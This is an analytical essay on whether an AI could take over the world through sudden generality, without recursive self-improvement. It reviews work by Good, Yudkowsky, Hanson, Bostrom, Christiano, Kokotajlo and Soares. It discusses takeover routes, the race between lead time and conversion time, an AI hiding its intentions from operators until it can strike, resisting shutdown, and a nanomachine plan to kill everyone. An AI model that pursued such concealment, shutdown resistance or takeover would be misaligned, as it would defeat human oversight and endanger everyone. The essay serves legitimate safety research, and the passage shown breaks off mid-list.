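# Whether an AI could take over through sudden generality alone, without recursive self-improvement

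## The question, and the old answer from self-improvement (1965 to 2014)

In an AI takeover, one or more AIs gain control of the world and humans cannot take it back. The best-known account of how this might happen dates from 1965. In it, an AI learns to design better AIs, which design better ones still, until a single system is so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Some researchers who once relied on this account now think a takeover would not require repeated redesign. They think that if an AI became general enough to learn any field, as humans can and chimpanzees cannot, it could overpower everyone with the abilities it had at that point. Their critics agree that such an AI would be dangerous, but expect it to compete with other AI systems, companies and states that could hold it in check.

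The question is whether sudden generality would be enough by itself for an AI to take over. The older argument depended a good deal on self-improvement, and anyone who drops self-improvement has to find something else to support the conclusion.

### Terms

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. The very fast rise in ability that people expect from this loop is called an intelligence explosion, or "foom" in slang. Its expected end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans in essentially every intellectual field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff can be fast or slow, and whether it happens inside one project or across many matters at least as much as its speed.

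A generality threshold is a level of ability past which a system can master fields outside its training. One more improvement by human developers could take a system past it, without any recursive self-improvement.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A misaligned AI without such a lead is a misaligned peer. Its power is comparable to that of other AIs, companies or states, so they can resist it. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a common argument for expecting peers, which is that growth will be continuous, projects will trade or steal one another's technology, and coalitions will form against the leader.

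Great ability does not guarantee the advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) imagined an AI whose copies together outproduce all of humanity while different owners direct different copies. No single party would then hold the advantage, and Grace thought this was the usual outcome for a new technology.

### How the loop was supposed to work

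I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

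Good did not explain why each round of redesign should be as productive as the one before, or discuss whether anyone else would have such a machine too. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated both questions in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky claimed that AI would probably go through a "fast, local" increase in capability, one that would take weeks or hours and happen to a single system in one place, leaving it far smarter than anything else around.

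His simplest illustration was a bond. Suppose it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest. After three years the owner has received $30, and the total grows along a straight line:

y = m · t

Now suppose the owner puts every payment into more bonds. The rate of growth then depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m · y, so y grows as e^(mt)

Yudkowsky thought human history had mostly been the first kind of process at the level of the brain. People invented farming, writing and science, and each invention helped with the next, but nobody could use these inventions to build themselves a better brain, something an AI could do. He used equations like these to argue that past trends were a poor guide, because the future would contain a feedback loop that the past lacked. He did not think that solving them would describe a real AI.

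Self-improvement need not lead to an explosion in ability. Yudkowsky gave examples of programs that had worked on themselves and then stopped improving. An optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) gets a single boost in speed from rewriting itself. EURISKO, a 1980s program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made some gains and then stalled. He inferred that this sort of feedback either dies away or grows explosively, and that steady, moderate improvement would require an unlikely coincidence in the rate of diminishing returns.

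Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described self-improvement using k, a number from reactor physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron leads. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, which left the physicist Enrico Fermi plenty of time to shut the pile down. That k included a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

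For AI the corresponding quantity is the return on thinking invested in better thinking. If it is low, each improvement takes more thinking than the last one made possible, and progress stalls. If it is slightly above break-even, the world economy speeds up but people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky expected a high return with a short delay, since an AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. His main evidence was that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the search for better brains had apparently not hit steep diminishing returns. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it concerns blind selection working on brains. Yudkowsky himself called for formal models that historical data could refute.

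### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. He wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve for a given amount of effort. Grace remarked in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on that chapter, that the relation is true by definition. The substantive question is what happens to the two quantities once an AI reaches human level.

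Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well fall at that point, or at least stay constant. A project with human-level software could buy more hardware and run more copies, and an AI that had just learned to read properly could learn the contents of a library in weeks. Optimization power would rise, at first because success attracts money and researchers. Later the system would reach what he called the crossover, where the system itself does most of the work of improving it. From then on, every gain in ability would add to the effort available for the next one.

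He gave a worked case. Let I be the system's intelligence and c a constant amount of effort from people outside it, and suppose the system becomes easier to improve as it grows, so that recalcitrance is 1/I. Before the system can contribute, the equation is

dI/dt = c · I

and Bostrom set c so that ability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system's own effort equals c, and the equation becomes

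dI/dt = (c + I) · I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just before month 18, the system is a thousand times more capable than it was at the crossover. At month 18 the formula gives infinity, but physical limits would have stopped the process earlier. These results depend almost entirely on the assumed recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant and the system does all the work, growth is only exponential.

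Grace used Google to estimate how close a real project would be to crossover. If the company made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time and finish the next improvement about 0.05% sooner. For the feedback to matter, a company's products would have to supply nearly everything the company needs. Grace also rebuilt Bostrom's argument as a chain of ten steps and did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the inference from fast progress before crossover to either an explosion or an early crossover. A participant in the same discussion added that an AI that reads well at human level would presumably have read most of the internet while getting there, so it would not then gain a large amount of knowledge suddenly. Language models have since learned to read by training on large amounts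 of internet text.

### The gap between projects

A fast takeoff is not enough for one project to take over the world, so Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next. To estimate the gap, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the fission bomb, the first satellite and the first human in space. The follower was between one and 60 months behind. If a takeoff lasts hours or days, the leader will almost certainly finish before the second project starts its own. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible if it lasts months or years.

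In the middle case, suppose the climb from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, with crossover after nine months, and one project is six months ahead. The two climbs overlap, but the leader finishes in month 12 and the follower reaches crossover only in month 15. For those three months, the leader has a superintelligence while its rival still relies mainly on human engineers. Bostrom judged that this would be enough for the leader to disable its rival for good.

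A made-up example shows what the feedback contributes. Two projects each start with an ability of 1, the second six months after the first. With feedback, each project's ability doubles every month, while without it, outside engineers add one unit a month.

| Month | Leader, with feedback | Follower, with feedback | Leader, without | Follower, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
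| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 13 | 7 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 262,144 | 25 | 19 |

With feedback, the project that started six months earlier stays 64 times ahead for as long as the doubling lasts, because both projects double at the same rate. The ratio would widen only if the growth rate rose over time, as in Bostrom's equation with falling recalcitrance. Without feedback, the earlier project stays six units ahead, and that lead matters less as both projects grow.

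In the classic argument, self-improvement therefore explained why the leader's advantage over everyone else would be large, why it would appear quickly, and why only one project would have it, since the improvements were changes that one system made to itself. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that such a process might need few outside inputs, so rivals could fail to notice it in its early stages. The third claim, that only one project would have the advantage, has the weakest support, because nothing in the equations prevents the follower from copying the leader's work.

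### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubted that rapid growth would happen within a single project. He accepted that growth could be rapid, and had himself predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. But he thought useful knowledge consists of many small pieces held by different people, who sell, leak and copy them all the time.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use the tools to improve themselves, keep the results secret and eventually dominate most industries. He expected investors to laugh at the plan, but he thought Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying something like it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in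 the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got a lot of details right, so a brilliant theory of cities wouldn't let a new city overtake all the others.

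Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it seems. Hanson listed factors that determine whether the winner of a technology race pulls far ahead or stays close to its competitors. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices or when a prize goes to whoever reaches it first. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's inputs narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. They disagreed about which factors would dominate for AI.

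Yudkowsky's best reply, in his 2013 report, compared economies with species. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans in this way because no human gene ever reached the chimpanzee gene pool. The crux is whether improvements to an AI can spread between projects, as knowledge spreads between countries, or stay within one project, as genes stay within a species. In 2013 AI projects used such different designs that one could hardly use another's parts, which favoured Yudkowsky's position. He conceded that this might change, and that the quick progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers shared their improvements, had moved him some way towards Hanson's. He also argued that if a single trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would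 find it in the same five seconds, however freely people traded everything else. That is true, but it makes the case for exclusivity depend entirely on speed.

Hanson's picture is not necessarily safe for humans either. Yudkowsky noted that in a world of many AIs that trade improvements, humans are the only party unable to install them. A group of AIs could still take over even if no single AI could.

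In a guest note to Grace's 2014 summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that an AI could take over by defeating the armies of the major powers, without outproducing everybody, and that it could steal resources instead of making them. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a firm that was becoming dominant was more likely to lose its assets to governments than to plunder everyone else. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities, and suddenly crossing a generality threshold would be such a jump.

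### What "without self-improvement" can mean

The idea of such a jump already appeared in the older texts as a side remark. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that human intelligence had been a break with the past even without recursive self-improvement, and that the small biological distance between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence. He hedged this heavily, noting that the two lineages had been separate long enough for many adaptations to add up, and that AI development by human engineers might look nothing like evolution.

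Bostrom described a mechanism that would produce a jump. Suppose an AI has one part full of specialized methods and another part that reasons generally. As long as the general part gives worse answers than the specialized part, improving it has no visible effect. Once its answers are better, the whole system improves at the pace of the general part, though nobody is working any harder. In 2014 this was one of several reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. It became a central reason later, especially when Nate Soares restated the danger in 2022 as a "sharp left turn".

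People who say that an AI could take over "without self-improvement" may mean any of three claims:

- **Self-improvement never happens.** AI research stays too hard for AI, or the returns fizzle, and an AI takes over anyway.
- **Self-improvement is not needed before takeover.** The loop may be running or not, but a sufficiently general AI would win without its help.
- **Self-improvement comes only after takeover.** An AI first gains control with the abilities it already has, and redesigns itself later, when nobody can interrupt it.

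Evidence affects these three claims differently. If AI systems come to do a large share of the research that produces their successors, and do it better each time, then the claim that self-improvement never happens is false, and the claim that it happens only after a takeover becomes much harder to defend. The claim that a takeover doesn't require self-improvement could still be true. This makes it the most interesting of the three, but it is also the hardest to test, because once self-improvement is under way, any AI that crosses the threshold will have benefited from it to some degree.

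Whichever claim they make, its defenders have to rebuild the route from ability to control in four steps.

In the first step, crossing the threshold must add a great deal of ability at once, across many fields, because no later rounds of redesign will make up a shortfall. The main support for this is the comparison with chimpanzees, which shows that a small change in brains can eventually have enormous effects. But the comparison doesn't clearly support a sudden leap, because modern humans lived for a very long time before they built anything that could dominate a planet.

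The next requirement is a lead over rivals. In the table above, a head start without feedback gives a project a fixed advantage. A leap in generality can make that advantage very large, but it disappears once a second project makes the same leap. The first system to make the leap therefore needs to be alone long enough to turn its ability into power.

That conversion is the third step, and the older argument largely left it to the superintelligence to work out. Yudkowsky's standard example was an AI that orders custom proteins by mail, with a 72-hour turnaround, and uses them to build molecular factories. Hanson replied that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. An AI that becomes general without repeatedly redesigning itself has to use roughly the abilities it had at that point to get money, machines, allies or weapons.

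Finally, the AI has to succeed against resistance. The United States was the only country with the fission bomb for 49 months and did not take over the world. Readers of Grace's notes argued over whether it could have. One thought that an early attack on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, might have been enough. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have defeated it.

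## Self-improvement becomes optional (2017 to 2021)

The idea that an AI might not need self-improvement to take over gained support because deep learning worked so well. By 2017, training large neural networks on data or through practice, which is called deep learning, had produced sudden gains in ability while humans still did the engineering. Yudkowsky drew his first lesson about this from a board game.

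### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, its strongest Go program to date. Earlier versions had learned from human experts' games and used separate networks to predict good moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned only by playing against itself. In each position it looked ahead through possible continuations, which gave it better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network towards those moves, which improved the next round of looking ahead. After three days the program was superhuman. It used only four of Google's specialized AI chips.

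This was a feedback loop but not recursive self-improvement, because the program didn't redesign the network or the training procedure that DeepMind's engineers had given it.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the same month, Yudkowsky took the result as evidence for his side of the old debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than the basic design of an AI, but AlphaGo Zero ignored centuries of human Go theory and played better for it. Hanson had also expected a capable AI to need components from many firms, whereas AlphaGo Zero was simple and came from one laboratory. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky concluded from this speed that "you don't even need self-improvement to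 get things that look like FOOM".

He admitted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise against itself without limit. Perhaps the real world contains facts that took people centuries to gather and that no AI could learn quickly. He wanted anyone relying on that assumption to write it down and watch for signs that it was false, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

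Yudkowsky gave the assumption too little credit. An AI trying to build factories or win wars can't first play millions of perfectly simulated practice games. Later language models also learned mostly from human writing, so accumulated human knowledge was a main source of their generality. But Yudkowsky made a fair point about design in a later conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He noted that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, covered many fields with a simpler architecture than even he had thought necessary.

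The Go result is weaker evidence that a leading project could stay ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky suggested that others couldn't readily copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's skill in using published ideas, or both. Competitors can buy or build chips and hire people, so neither advantage guarantees a lasting lead.

### When self-improvement stopped being necessary

MIRI arranged a series of long text conversations in September 2021 and published them later that year. In one, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why the older argument had emphasized self-improvement so heavily. Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on his strongest argument against Hanson and had overlooked a more boring possibility, that people could simply train systems with far more computing power. He called this "a way of getting powerful capabilities without RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

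Yudkowsky still expected a sufficiently smart AI to foom if its developers lost control of it. He said he had always meant that self-improvement would make an already capable AI much more capable, rather than get AI to human-level generality. In a follow-up exchange, he discussed this distinction with Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He told Tallinn that ability might rise quickly for a while just because developers added computing power or training time. Separately, he said, an AI that became capable enough could go on to reach superintelligence. He thought a mind as able as the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely do so if it could read its own source code and experiment on copies of itself.

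Ngo, still unsatisfied, argued that anyone in 2008 who knew a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have been less sure that recursive self-improvement was the right idea for thinking about the danger. He suggested that the same caution might apply to Yudkowsky's other abstractions. Yudkowsky answered that an argument can still be correct even if a surprise makes something else happen first.

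*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) is the clearest early statement that self-improvement might play no part before human extinction. Soares very probably had this piece in mind in his June 2022 essay on the sharp left turn, which links to it. In a footnote to that essay, an imaginary reader recalls that Soares said this "somewhere else".

In 2003 Yudkowsky's best guess was that advanced AI would begin as a "seed AI", small and clean enough to understand its own code and take over the work of improving it. Deep learning instead produces enormous networks that nobody understands well, and such a network may find itself just as hard to understand. For this reason, Soares and Bensinger thought it entirely possible that an AI could master nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-sized machines, well enough to kill everyone before it could work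 out how to improve itself. They also saw a decent chance that self-improvement would play an important early role, so they claimed only that a takeover might not need it.

This seems to have been a real change of mind, although Soares and Bensinger presented the old emphasis on self-improvement mainly as a reply to people like Hanson, who doubted that AI could far outstrip humanity. A reader objected that MIRI, under its earlier name of the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a seed AI. The objection seems right, and Soares and Bensinger themselves say that a seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess. He and they changed their minds because of evidence about how fast training can raise ability, but none of that evidence concerned whether an AI that stopped improving after training could defeat everyone else.

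### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano, who had contributed to Grace's reading group, became the main defender of a slower path. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He thought the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, giving its owners nearly as much economic growth and military power as the better one would. The first AI that could have overwhelmed the world of 2018 would therefore arrive in a world where companies and armies had been using its predecessors for some time.

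Profit was one reason to expect AI that could transform the world to arrive before AI that could take it over. If a project could raise the money to train an AI that could take over, then six months earlier somebody would have profited from spending half as much on one that could only transform the world. A rival could also have spent less, sooner, on a large military advantage and used it to seize the leader's assets.

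Christiano applied similar reasoning to generality. Developers want useful systems, so if generality is extremely useful, they will accept slow and expensive designs to get it early, and the first general AIs will be weak. He thought chimpanzees were a poor guide because evolution never selected them for usefulness. A trait can change abruptly when nobody is optimizing it, but engineers will be optimizing AI directly for usefulness.

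Christiano turned the disagreement into a testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in modern economic history. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

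An example of Christiano's, which appears in *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows where the line falls. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that

total output = human output + AI output

and let human output be 100. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that, AI output was only about 1, so the total had risen from 101 to 200. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall, and the four-year doubling comes first. Now let AI output grow tenfold a year instead. The first one-year doubling takes the total from 112.5 to 225, after four years in which it had grown by only about an eighth. Christiano would count that as a fast takeoff. He later raised his probability of one from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

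The test measures growth across the whole world. It can't show whether one project is ahead of the others, so a slow takeoff by this standard could still have a single winner.

### Yudkowsky's answers

In his September 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky first went through *Takeoff speeds* section by section. He granted that a weaker version of a technology usually comes first but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that the first nuclear pile to reach criticality had been almost critical an hour earlier, and that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer weren't aeroplanes that flew a bit more slowly.

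His example about concealment bears most directly on takeover. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have good reason to behave and wait, but it could act once it was certain of hiding everything. A small gain in ability would then completely change its behaviour, and people who expected a series of steadily worsening incidents might never see one.

He also expected the weaker systems to have little effect on the economy, because regulators and slow institutions would hold them back. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes most of the time. He expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so the four-year doubling would never happen. That month he told Ngo that he expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialized self-driving cars. Companies now sell rides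 in driverless cars, so in that case at least, institutions have held back an ordinary AI product less than he assumed.

Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology and far less than 10% of the human impact. Evolution, whatever it was selecting for, had produced a small change that opened up many fields at once, so such changes must exist. This is a good argument against the idea that generality can only come in small pieces. It doesn't show that engineers who are deliberately looking for generality will find it late and all at once, and he accepted that it was very plausible that generality would first appear in systems weaker than humans. But he added that such a system might also have skills no early human had, such as writing code, and that its developers could then give it 100 times as much computing power, so it might not stay weak for long.

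When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this live, Christiano attributed the jump in Go to how little anyone had spent on it before DeepMind put a large team to work. He expected general AI to attract far more money. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he imagined trillions by the time it mattered. In a field that crowded, he thought, one laboratory would rarely find a large, cheap improvement that everyone else had missed. Yudkowsky said his picture of the future came close to ruling out spending on this scale.

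Christiano had not dropped self-improvement either. Although he expected gradual change, by 2021 he relied on AI speeding up AI research at least as much as Yudkowsky did. He thought AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps double it again six months later and again three months after that. He made one large exception to his gradual forecast, which was that a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or for some reason couldn't, and then suddenly changed course.

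### A slow takeoff with one winner

In a 2019 post on soft takeoff, published by AI Impacts, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single project or AI could come to dominate even if growth were gradual. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw a chance of 30% or more that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

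He started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once steamships had iron hulls. Germany as it was in 1939, he estimated, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If a lead of roughly 30 years was enough in the industrial era, a much shorter one should be enough when progress is faster:

technological lead = lead in years × speed of progress

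A three-year lead at 10 times the old speed equals 30 years of progress at the old speed, as does a lead of 0.3 years at 100 times the old speed.

Kokotajlo didn't think the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, because it would have everyone's public discoveries plus its own secret ones. He expected secrets to last long enough because spying and leaking depend on people and would not become 10 times faster just because technological progress did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also doubted that a coalition could pool AI research as easily as countries can agree on an embargo.

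His numbers imply a smaller lead than he stated. In his scenario, the leader's margin narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress, and much of that range is below 30 years.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because of a deeper problem. He had treated a lead in secret ideas as if it were the same as a lead in calendar time. Suppose every project gains 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If progress then speeds up tenfold for everybody, the followers gain 100 ideas a year and can close the gap in less than four months. The leader's 30 ideas still amount to three years of progress at the old speed, not the 30 years that a three-year calendar lead would now represent. A calendar lead survives the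 acceleration only if the leader produces most of its own progress, which self-improvement inside one project was supposed to make possible.

The reason progress would be 10 to 100 times faster also matters. Kokotajlo left the intelligence explosion out of his simple model and noted that including it would widen the gap quickly. But in Christiano's forecast, a good part of the acceleration comes from AI doing AI research. Economists now study this process as recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), which assesses risks from the most advanced AI systems, describes a paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that models how AI might speed up AI research. A slow takeoff therefore still involves self-improvement, spread over many laboratories and their suppliers.

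The one way to leave out recursive self-improvement is to suppose that AI makes research on weapons, medicine or manufacturing much faster while contributing little to its own design. Progress would speed up and then hold at the faster rate, and a lead of the same duration would still cover more technology than before. This is possible but narrower than the scenario Kokotajlo borrowed from Christiano.

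### Lead time against conversion time

An AI's lead time runs from the moment it crosses a generality threshold until a rival does. Its conversion time runs from the same moment until no coalition could undo what it has gained. If rivals would resist, the advantage is decisive only when

conversion time < lead time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a six-month lead and needs three months for conversion. By the time the second system crosses the threshold, the first has been beyond challenge for three months. If the lead is instead two months and conversion takes twelve, the second system arrives when the first still has ten months of work left, and others may follow in that time. The first AI might be equally intelligent in both cases, but in the second it is a misaligned peer, at least for now.

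A lead is long enough only if it lasts longer than it takes to convert it into a takeover. Even a six-month lead is too short if conversion takes seven months. The gaps in Bostrom's Cold War examples could be long enough or too short, depending on how long conversion takes.

The length of the first AI's lead depends mainly on how it crosses the threshold. If its developers found an unusual idea and kept it secret, a six-month lead is plausible. If they crossed by spending more on a method that everyone uses, a competitor with similar chips may need only a few weeks to catch up. Leads would therefore tend to be shorter in the crowded, well-funded field Christiano pictures than in Yudkowsky's scenario of isolated prototypes. In the first of the 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a best case in which only "a very few" actors would have general AI for between three months and two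 years. Yudkowsky was describing the time humans would have to prevent a catastrophe. An AI's lead over its nearest rival could be shorter, even in his best case, because "a very few" may be more than one.

The dispute over conversion time is mostly about which steps an AI could skip. In the scenario Yudkowsky described to Tallinn, microscopic machines kill everyone within the same second. But conversion also includes the hidden preparation before that strike, in which the AI has to design the machines, get somebody or something to build them, and fix whatever doesn't work the first time. If thought can replace most of the experiments, three months may be more than it needs. If the AI needs factories, money and armed force, twelve months may not be enough. In Christiano's changed world, automated factories would give an AI more to seize, but defenders with good AI of their own would be harder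 to surprise.

The two times also affect each other. Yudkowsky thought an AI that felt safe would keep preparing in secret until it was almost certain to succeed, but would act sooner if it expected humans to switch on a competitor. A short lead could therefore push an AI into an early attempt that might fail.

Self-improvement could extend an AI's lead and help it find quicker routes to power. An AI that can turn its ability into power within weeks may not need to improve itself, but one that faces ten more months of work alongside a rival has a strong reason to try. Yudkowsky expected an AI in hiding to spend some of its time redesigning itself.

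## The sharp left turn: sudden generality as the danger (2022)

An AI that could take over with the abilities it already had would not need to use its lead to redesign itself. In *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), Soares guessed that such an AI would arise when one team's system started to generalize well to subjects far outside its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. Its developers would probably not have trained it for its greatest feats. Soares compared this to the Moon landing, which people managed without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

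Soares called this moment a sharp left turn, and he expected the AI's alignment to fail at the same time. In his example, an imaginary company called OpenMind trains its AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play. The AI learns this easily, and the company concludes that alignment is easy too. Then the AI becomes able to reason well about unfamiliar subjects, including what it would lose by being shut down, and it starts to resist shutdown and deceive people. If he is right, developers would see good test results until shortly before they lost control.

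He thought AIs would eventually reach this point because accurate thinking has a simple structure that is much the same in every field. Many kinds of training therefore teach the same general lessons, and a system that has learned enough of them can apply them almost anywhere. It doesn't have to learn them perfectly, since humans are not especially rational and still outdo chimpanzees at a huge range of tasks.

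In a footnote, Soares answers an imaginary reader who asks whether he is talking about recursive self-improvement. He says self-improvement might happen and is one way to take the sharp left turn, but he means "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He adds that humans surpass other animals even though they cannot redesign their own minds.

Soares cut the essay out of a longer piece and was not very happy with it. Much of it states his position without defending it, and he gives half a sentence to how an AI would go from mastering several sciences to threatening the world.

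### Could a larger actor stop it?

Soares himself raised the obvious objection that before a small team could build an AI good enough at biotechnology to kill everyone, a larger actor such as a state would surely have one slightly worse at it. The state could then use its AI to stop any single system from taking control of the future.

He replied that we have only one real example of intelligence developing, and in that example capabilities suddenly began to grow much faster. Natural selection produced *Homo sapiens*, which went far past all other species on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. If AI development includes a similar acceleration, systems before and after it might have similar designs but enormously different capabilities. The state's slightly worse AI would then be like a chimpanzee facing a human.

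Soares also listed the answers he usually got. Some people said that natural selection was not optimizing very intelligently, and others that humans had not risen so far above the trend. Still others thought that humans had won simply by inventing culture, and that nothing growing up inside an existing culture could beat them in the same way. Soares declined to argue with these answers, remarking that failing to believe in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. That may be a fair comment on how researchers choose their problems, but it doesn't answer their objections.

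His own measures also count somewhat against his argument. Humans were worse at flying than sparrows until the first balloon flights in 1783, so their airspeed rose sharply only very long after they crossed the threshold in intelligence. Someone could accept that AI will follow a curve of this shape and still expect the state to have plenty of time.

Soares said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass some important level of ability without a sharp left turn. He admitted it was awkward that he expected little further warning before the turn, since this meant people who doubted him in 2022 would probably go on doubting him until it was too late.

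His argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately:

- An AI's abilities extend to many fields for which nobody trained it.
- They extend to all of those fields at about the same time.
- The change is abrupt.
- Alignment methods that used to work stop working.
- People fail to prevent the change or to correct the AI while it is happening, because they notice too late or because they notice and cannot find a fix in time.

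The danger does not strictly require the change to be abrupt or to reach every field at once, though either would make it worse.

An AI could become more general abruptly if its developers fixed one weakness that limited many of its skills. Suppose an AI is getting steadily better at chemistry, programming and planning, but loses track of its work after an hour, so these skills are of little use on long projects. If its developers then give it a lasting memory, it can suddenly finish long projects in all three fields, although no single skill has jumped. This is probably the most believable way to get a leap in generality, but it is a bad way to get a long lead, because a rival whose AI has the same skills and the same weakness only needs to learn what the fix was.

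Even if all five claims are true, they describe an AI with broad abilities and bad goals that its developers failed to correct. They don't establish that it could defeat everyone else.

### Power without human help

Yudkowsky had addressed that question the same month in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster that MIRI later reissued. He wrote that an AI with sufficiently high cognitive powers would not find it hard to reach overpowering capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". It would need only a moderately wide channel for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. The independence matters because an AI that still relied on people to run its power stations and make its chips would lose both if it killed them.

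Yudkowsky's example expands on the mail-order proteins he used in 2008. The AI sends DNA sequences to companies that return the matching proteins, and it pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds machines able to copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These machines spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do, so a flaw in this plan would not refute him. But his short conversion time depends on some plan of this kind working.

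Yudkowsky said that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he heard this less after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 program. He had a point that people can call things impossible too soon. But predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a self-copying factory that works the first time.

In *AGI Ruin* self-improvement is one option among several. Yudkowsky gave five examples of systems dangerous enough that a misaligned one would kill everybody. In two of them the AI makes itself smarter or builds a smarter successor. The rest do without that:

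- an AI whose owners have authorized it to build nanotechnology;
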